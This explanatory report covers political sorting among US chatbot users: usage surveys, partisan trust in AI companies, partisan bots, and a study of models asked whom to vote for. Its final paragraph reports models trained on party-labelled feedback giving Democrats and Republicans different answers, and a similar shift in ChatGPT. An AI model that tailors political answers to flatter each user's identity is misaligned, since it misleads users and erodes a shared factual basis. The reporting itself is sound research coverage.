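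Törnberg and colleagues did not test the third step on real people. Heseltine and colleagues showed that political identity predicts which existing systems people choose, but not that people would notice the differences that audience feedback produces and choose on that basis. It is also unclear how much commercial assistants learn from their own users, since companies disclose little about how they use feedback.

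### How far sorting has gone

Few Americans have replaced ChatGPT with a rival that suits their politics. In the Pew Research Center survey from February 2026, about 5% of adults, or one in ten chatbot users, used chatbots but not ChatGPT. Even if all of them belonged to one party, about four-fifths of that party's chatbot users would still use ChatGPT, assuming each party accounts for half of chatbot users. At most 14% of adults used Grok or Claude, the two systems that divided the parties in the experiment by Heseltine and colleagues.

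Chatbot users are much less separated than the most committed viewers of cable news. But Pew's figures show only which chatbots people ever use, and someone might use ChatGPT for work and Grok for politics. The requests on X suggest that people divide more when they want a political claim checked, although people who ask a bot publicly on X may not resemble chatbot users in general.

Democrats use AI at work more than Republicans do. Bloom and Makridis (2026) found in *The Politics of AI* that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used it at least weekly in their jobs in late 2025. The paper's updated version reports 30.1% and 25% for early 2026, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for education. Democrats seem to use AI more because more of them have degrees and jobs where it is useful, so the gap is poor evidence of political sorting.

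Trust in AI companies has become more partisan. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, but the parties had barely differed two years earlier. In a poll reported by Axios, OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024. Anthropic's score differed by only 1 point between the parties, even after its public dispute with the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses of its technology.

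Republicans trust AI companies more than Democrats do, although most assistants lean left. People can trust a company without believing that its product is neutral. Among DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Left-wing organisers, for their part, have started a campaign called QuitGPT to urge people to cancel their subscriptions. ChatGPT could lose influence on both sides for different reasons. It would then narrow the gap between the parties less, but it wouldn't necessarily lose one party's users to a rival.

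Users who want a partisan assistant already have some options. Brookings found that chatbots on conservative social media sites were beginning to divide the market, though they varied in quality. Andrew Hall told Stanford's business school that separate models for different political views might make people feel less coerced, because no company would dictate values to everyone. He also worried that such models would tell people only what they already believed.

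The mainstream models can also differ sharply when forced to take sides. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that the research team Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American elections. When they named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. But Convovo used the developer interfaces and told the models not to avoid the question. The consumer apps refused to answer it, so ordinary users would rarely see this difference.

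A company can also keep users from both parties by giving them different answers. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on feedback that identified each user's party. Afterwards, Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19% to 24% of new questions, compared with 3% to 4% for Qwen. This could give people less reason to switch assistants, but they would no longer all receive the same message. The Algorithms+Elections Project found a small shift of this kind in ChatGPT, so some political separation can occur even among people who use the same assistant.
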